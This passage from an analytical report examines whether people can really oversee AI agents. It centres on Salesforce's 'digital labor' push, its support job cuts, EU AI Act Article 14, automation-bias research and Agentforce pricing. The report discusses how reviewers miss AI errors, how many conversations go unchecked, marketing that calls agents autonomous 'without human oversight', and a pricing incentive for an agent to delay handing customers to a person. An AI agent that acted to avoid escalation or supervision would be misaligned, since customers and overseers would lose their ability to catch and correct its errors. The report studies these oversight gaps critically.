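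Goldman answered first that smart companies curate the data, pointing AI at decades of their own records instead of relying on a generic model. This should make the advice more relevant, but it doesn't tell a leader which records the AI overlooked or misread. She added that companies supervise the results, for example by checking that the tone suits the brand, and hold people accountable for outcomes. A leader can judge tone by reading a page, but can't judge a summary of 50,000 customer comments that way. Holding someone accountable for a strategy also doesn't establish who shaped it. Goldman insisted that people "have to be" at the helm, but that doesn't explain how they would meet this obligation.

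Her examples are more helpful. Nike used AI to help design a shoe for a marathon runner, who saw holes in the back and knew from experience that they would collect dirt. He could correct the design because his knowledge didn't come from the AI. A leader who knows the market only through AI summaries has no independent knowledge to check them against.

Goldman also recommended intentional pauses, either after AI makes a recommendation or before a person delegates a task. Her team calls the second kind "human goes first". At IKEA, designers wanted a new couch concept, but the AI kept producing the usual boxy one. When they started with their own ideas instead, such as "campfire" and "gathering space", they arrived at a couch with an aluminium frame light enough to carry in one hand.

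This is her best answer, and it fits the research on deciding first, but the IKEA story is about originality rather than control, which is what Vaidyanathan was asking about. A leader could apply the same method by writing down what they expect before opening the AI's analysis, then investigating any disagreement. That works when the leader knows enough to have an opinion, but it helps much less in the situation Vaidyanathan described, where the AI has gathered more than the leader could read.

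Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw incorrect AI suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. When the AI gave only a label and that label was wrong, tutors answered 66% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 76% for participants recruited online.

The same problem arises in an ordinary escalation, when the employee receives the agent's summary of the conversation. If the agent has misunderstood the customer, its summary may repeat the mistake, and the employee will start from that mistake. Under "human goes first," the employee would read the customer's words before the summary. This takes longer, but a company could do it for 278 cases, even if it couldn't for 10,000.

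### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for some of this supervision. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This requirement does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

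An agent that answers questions about orders would normally fall outside these rules, but one that screens job applicants would fall under Annex III. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human at the helm could satisfy it. Its wording on detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which activeMind.legal reproduces, is close to Goldman's description. But the article requires more than she does. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output), particularly when the system supplies information for human decisions, which is the situation Vaidyanathan raised.

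Awareness is the weakest part of the requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts a hard-to-enforce duty on providers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The coding experiment supports this criticism. Dissanayake and colleagues had warned their participants about the limits of the checks, but most of the hidden faults still got through. A provider might meet the requirement by putting a warning in the manual, even if the reviewer still has three minutes for each case.

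## How the idea fits Salesforce's claims about digital labor

Salesforce uses the term "digital labor" for AI agents sold as workers that add to or replace human staff. It sells them partly on the promise that customers will need fewer employees, but customers still need some employees to supervise the agents.

Benioff made digital labor central to his pitch to investors on 3 December 2024. Salesforce's *FQ3 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2024) records him announcing "the rise of digital labor" and saying productivity was "no longer tied to workforce growth". He said agents "are not tools" but were becoming collaborators, nine months after the company had presented its assistant as a copilot. Two weeks after the call, Fortune published *Agentic AI is a 'new labor model'* (2024), and Salesforce soon quoted him on building "a limitless workforce". In early 2025 he told Cloud Wars, a trade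 publication, that digital labor was a "multi-trillion-dollar" market.

Digital labor covers two kinds of agents. Some do work that nobody was doing. Benioff's example on the call was College Possible, a non-profit that built a virtual counsellor for students. Human counsellors are scarce, with about one for every 500 students in California. Other agents do work that employees already do. Salesforce had just put one on its own help site, and Benioff expected it to take over between a quarter and a half of the company's yearly support cases. He said this would let Salesforce "rebalance" its headcount, and that he wanted to hire 1,000 to 2,000 more salespeople.

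### "Fact checkers" and "less heads"

In July 2025, Benioff argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment. He told Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*, that every AI needs a human fact checker. He also estimated that AI was doing 30 to 50% of the work inside Salesforce. In an interview released on 29 August by the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show, he said he had reduced his support staff "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* quotes the figures he gave.

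| | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff | "constantly moving people around" | from 9,000 to about 5,000 |
| Conversations with customers | about 1 million by agents, 1 million by people | about 1.5 million by agents, 1.5 million by people |
| Quality | about 90% accuracy with Salesforce's data | satisfaction scores "about the same" |
| Why people are needed | to check facts, because AI makes mistakes | to work alongside agents |

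The job cuts didn't strictly contradict Benioff's earlier assurances, although UC Today's *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs* called them a "stark contradiction." A company can nearly halve one department without causing mass unemployment, and Benioff had already said in July that he was hiring no more support staff. But when Kahn asked him directly whether support workers were moving to other roles or the workforce was shrinking, he didn't mention a reduction. Salesforce says the team shrank through attrition and redeployment. These rarely remove 4,000 people in a month, so most of those workers had presumably left the team by the time he answered.

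The two statements conflict more seriously over what the remaining people do. A fact checker reads what the AI wrote, but the 5,000 support staff mostly handle the half of the conversations that the agents don't. *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) describes these staff as "escalation points". Benioff told Kahn that people had to stay "in the loop", the phrase Salesforce had dropped the year before, but he never claimed that anyone checked the agents' 1.5 million conversations. If 90% accuracy means that one conversation in ten contains an error, about 150,000 of those conversations contained one.

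The satisfaction scores are weak reassurance. A customer may give a confident wrong answer a good rating before discovering the error. Agents also probably got the easier questions, in which case equal scores could mean that they did worse than people would have with the same customers.

Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Kahn reports that agents resolved 85% of service inquiries, although agents and people were having equal numbers of conversations. Salesforce's later figures for its help site are lower (63%, then 70%), so the company may have changed what it counts. Support costs had fallen by 17%, while support staff had fallen by 44%. The AI has its own costs, and some of the departures may have come too late to affect the cost figure. Benioff's "30 to 50%" is the least informative figure because he didn't say how he measured work.

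### Whether oversight uses up the savings

The case against Salesforce's position is that overseeing agents takes people with time and expertise, but customers buy digital labor so that they can employ fewer people. A successful sale therefore tends to remove the people needed to oversee the agents.

Few critics make this argument about "human at the helm" itself. Mitchell and colleagues come closest, but their criticism of Salesforce concerns reviewers' attention, not staffing. The full argument is an inference from narrower complaints:

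- Kristian McCann, a trade journalist, objects to Benioff's messaging on jobs. McCann (2025), in *Examining the Timing of Salesforce's AI-Fueled Job Cuts Announcement*, asks whether the announcement prepared investors for a weak forecast.
- Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the technology industry, told CNBC that growth at all costs "ruins people's lives" and can leave customers with an "inferior product", according to Neowin's *Salesforce CEO accused of ruining the lives of thousands of people*.
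- Evan Dunn, head of marketing at the company TitanX, says customers are still waiting for results that match the hype. IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce's data privacy* quotes him.
- Brian Soby, co-founder of the security company AppOmni, told IT Brew that an agent can do only what the customer has allowed. He puts the burden on customers to understand what that is.

Soby's point supports Goldman's emphasis on limits set in advance, but it also supports the first premise, since a company needs someone who understands the permissions. Benioff gave evidence for the second premise when he told Kahn that AI lets a company increase its "span of control" and reduce its layers of management. That means fewer managers, each responsible for more, in addition to the smaller support team.

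Salesforce can answer that much digital labor doesn't replace anyone. Benioff says the company failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers over 26 years because it lacked the staff, and agents can now contact them. This weakens the claim that agents always displace people, but it doesn't help with oversight. Each of those calls is new work to supervise, and the company has no employees who used to make them and know how they go wrong.

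A better answer is that checking a conversation takes much less time than having one. At three minutes each, reading all 1.5 million of the agents' conversations would take 75,000 hours, or about 50 full-time employees over nine months. At ten minutes each, it would take about 170 employees. Salesforce reduced its support team by 4,000 people. These are rough estimates, and the reviewers would miss some errors and find others only after the customer had acted on them. But the estimates suggest that a company can check its service agents thoroughly and still keep most of the savings. They also weaken Goldman's argument from volume, at least for customer support, where reading everything is expensive but possible, and a company that leaves most conversations unread is choosing to save that money.

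### Who checks the conversations nobody escalates

Salesforce published a reply to criticism of its job cuts under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing". The company says it has moved hundreds of employees to growing parts of the business and is adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services. It has also created jobs such as "AI conversation designer". Shein reports that a spokesperson had earlier said more plainly that agents had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left.

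The part of the reply most relevant to oversight is about Zachary Stauber, who leads the team that runs Agentforce on the help site. When he needed to double the group that evaluates the agent's answers and conversations, he recruited from the support organisation. This is good practice because people who have spent years answering Salesforce's customers can recognise a plausible wrong answer that an outsider would accept.

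But the reply groups together people with very different jobs. An employee who takes an escalated case sees a conversation the agent failed to finish, while an evaluator can examine one it finished alone. At the time of the reply, the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of questions. If that rate applied throughout, about 1.6 million conversations ended without an employee. Neither the thousands of remaining support staff nor the people who moved to sales check those conversations.

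The evaluators are therefore the people "at the helm" for most of what the agent does, and Salesforce says only that their number doubled, which could mean from five to ten or from 100 to 200. The reply also describes redeployed support engineers as working on "adoption and attrition prevention", which means getting customers to use the product and keep paying for it. These are reasonable business aims, but an evaluator who also has to encourage adoption has a reason to judge the agent leniently.

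Recruiting evaluators may also become harder. Stauber could draw on a large support team that had learned the job by answering customers. If Salesforce doesn't replace the people who leave, fewer employees will gain that experience, and the questions that still reach them will mostly be unusual. The company will have to train evaluators deliberately.

### "Without human oversight"

Salesforce's marketing has sometimes directly contradicted its approach to oversight. *What is Agentic AI?*, a company page by Sung, defined agentic AI in a May 2025 version as technology that lets agents "act autonomously without human oversight". It listed autonomy as a main feature, which it described as performing tasks "without human oversight or direction". However, the same page later gave an example of an agent that processes insurance claims only up to a set amount before a person reviews them.

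IT Brew quoted the definition in October 2025, next to IBM's more cautious "limited supervision". The same article quoted Goldman on finding "the right moment for a person to step in". That is hard to reconcile with the definition, though IT Brew didn't remark on the mismatch.

Salesforce has since changed the wording. An August 2026 version of *What is Agentic AI?*, by Silvio Savarese, the company's chief scientist for AI research, describes agents as operating "without constant human oversight" and with "minimal human supervision". It also describes human supervision as key to using agents safely. Adding "constant" turns a denial of oversight into something close to Goldman's position.

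However, the revision is incomplete, because the 2026 page still includes the claim that agentic systems "can set their own goals", which is supposed to be the job of the person at the helm. A table on the page describes the division of work better, with an agent that plans how to reach an objective such as keeping more customers. The loose wording is probably marketing enthusiasm rather than a description of how Agentforce works, but a manager could reasonably conclude from it that an agent needs less direction than Goldman recommends.

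### Whether the prices discourage escalation

Whatever a company's escalation rules, it has to pay for each conversation that goes to a person. These are the main charges on Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* as of August 2026:

| Way of paying | Price | Effect of a handoff on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | $2 | None, because the price is flat |
| Flex Credits | $0.10 for a standard action | The agent takes fewer paid actions |
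| Help Agent, a prepackaged service agent | $2 per resolution | No charge |
| Add-on for employees' use of agents | from $125 per user per month | None |

Salesforce introduced per-action pricing in May 2025. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) found that credits, conversations, user licences and resolutions were still on sale in October.

For the company buying the agent, wages usually matter more than any of these charges. If an employee costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on an escalated case, the handoff costs $5 in wages. A company that pays per conversation has also spent $2 on the agent, while one that pays per resolution has not. Paying per resolution therefore makes escalation cheaper, but it still costs more than letting the agent finish.

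*AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that Salesforce now earns nothing when a service agent hands an issue to a person. Because Salesforce also designs the prepackaged agent, it has a financial reason to make the agent persist a little longer before offering a human. There is no evidence that Salesforce has acted on this incentive, and a customer could limit the effect by setting strict escalation rules.

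The definition of a resolution matters more than the price. *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* notes that Salesforce bases the charge on the end customer's satisfaction signal, and asks who decides when a conversation counts as resolved. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* expects haggling and "fuzzy math". If a customer were satisfied with a wrong answer, the conversation would look like a success to everyone involved and would be billed as one.

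Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of its software, that it can supply full transcripts if a buyer disputes a charge. A buyer could use them to audit the charges, but the refunds wouldn't cover the cost. If one conversation in 100 is wrong and each takes three minutes to read, the buyer would spend $150 in wages to recover $2.

Custom contracts could create a stronger incentive to avoid handoffs. Some tie Salesforce's fee to a company's savings from automating customer service, according to Dong Jing's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件"定价模式"* (2026), which summarises The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI*. Under such a contract, both parties lose money whenever a person takes over. By contrast, some Help Agent customers pay by login or by member for unlimited resolutions, so a handoff doesn't reduce Salesforce's fee.

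Goldman offers a commercial reason to escalate under any of these plans. She told CXOTalk that a company might deflect every call and then find that more customers leave, because some wanted to talk to a person. She urged companies to consider value to the customer as well as efficiency. The warning is sound, but the savings appear in the support budget straight away, while lost customers show up later and often in another department's figures. This commercial incentive also protects only customers who know they have had bad service.

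### Staffing and messaging in 2026

Salesforce has continued to promote digital labor while denying that it is meant to replace people. In April 2026, Angelo (2026) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won't kill entry-level jobs* that Benioff was hiring 1,000 graduates. In May, Vala Afshar, the company's chief digital evangelist, said it was "building a workforce of AIs" but not to displace humans. As evidence, he said in Rediff's *Salesforce To Create 'Digital Labour Platforms', Not Replace Humans* (2026) that Salesforce had expanded its sales team without hiring by retraining 3,000 employees for sales roles. The retraining benefited those employees but also left 3,000 fewer jobs for outsiders.

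In June, Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reported that Benioff credited AI with a 30% rise in productivity. The same month, *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) listed the Agentforce team among those affected. A third round in August cut 133 jobs, including those of software and technical-support engineers. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of AI in the official filings, and Salesforce had not said whether automation was the cause.

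These cuts are small compared with a workforce of roughly 80,000. Benioff put the total at 75,000 in July 2025, so the company as a whole does not appear to have shrunk. Its own figures suggest a shift from support towards sales, which fits the claim that agents change jobs more than they eliminate them, but the shift doesn't show that enough people are watching the agents.

At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September, Asymbl described a more direct way to combine the two ideas. The company counts "digital workers" as half its workforce, and Knight reports that it assigns each one to a human manager and measures how each one performs. Every agent therefore has a named supervisor, but how much control that person has depends on how many agents they manage and what other work they do.

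Salesforce began another round of layoffs in November. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Lays Off Manager* (2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how many jobs it cut, so outsiders cannot tell whether the layoffs included people who evaluate its agents.
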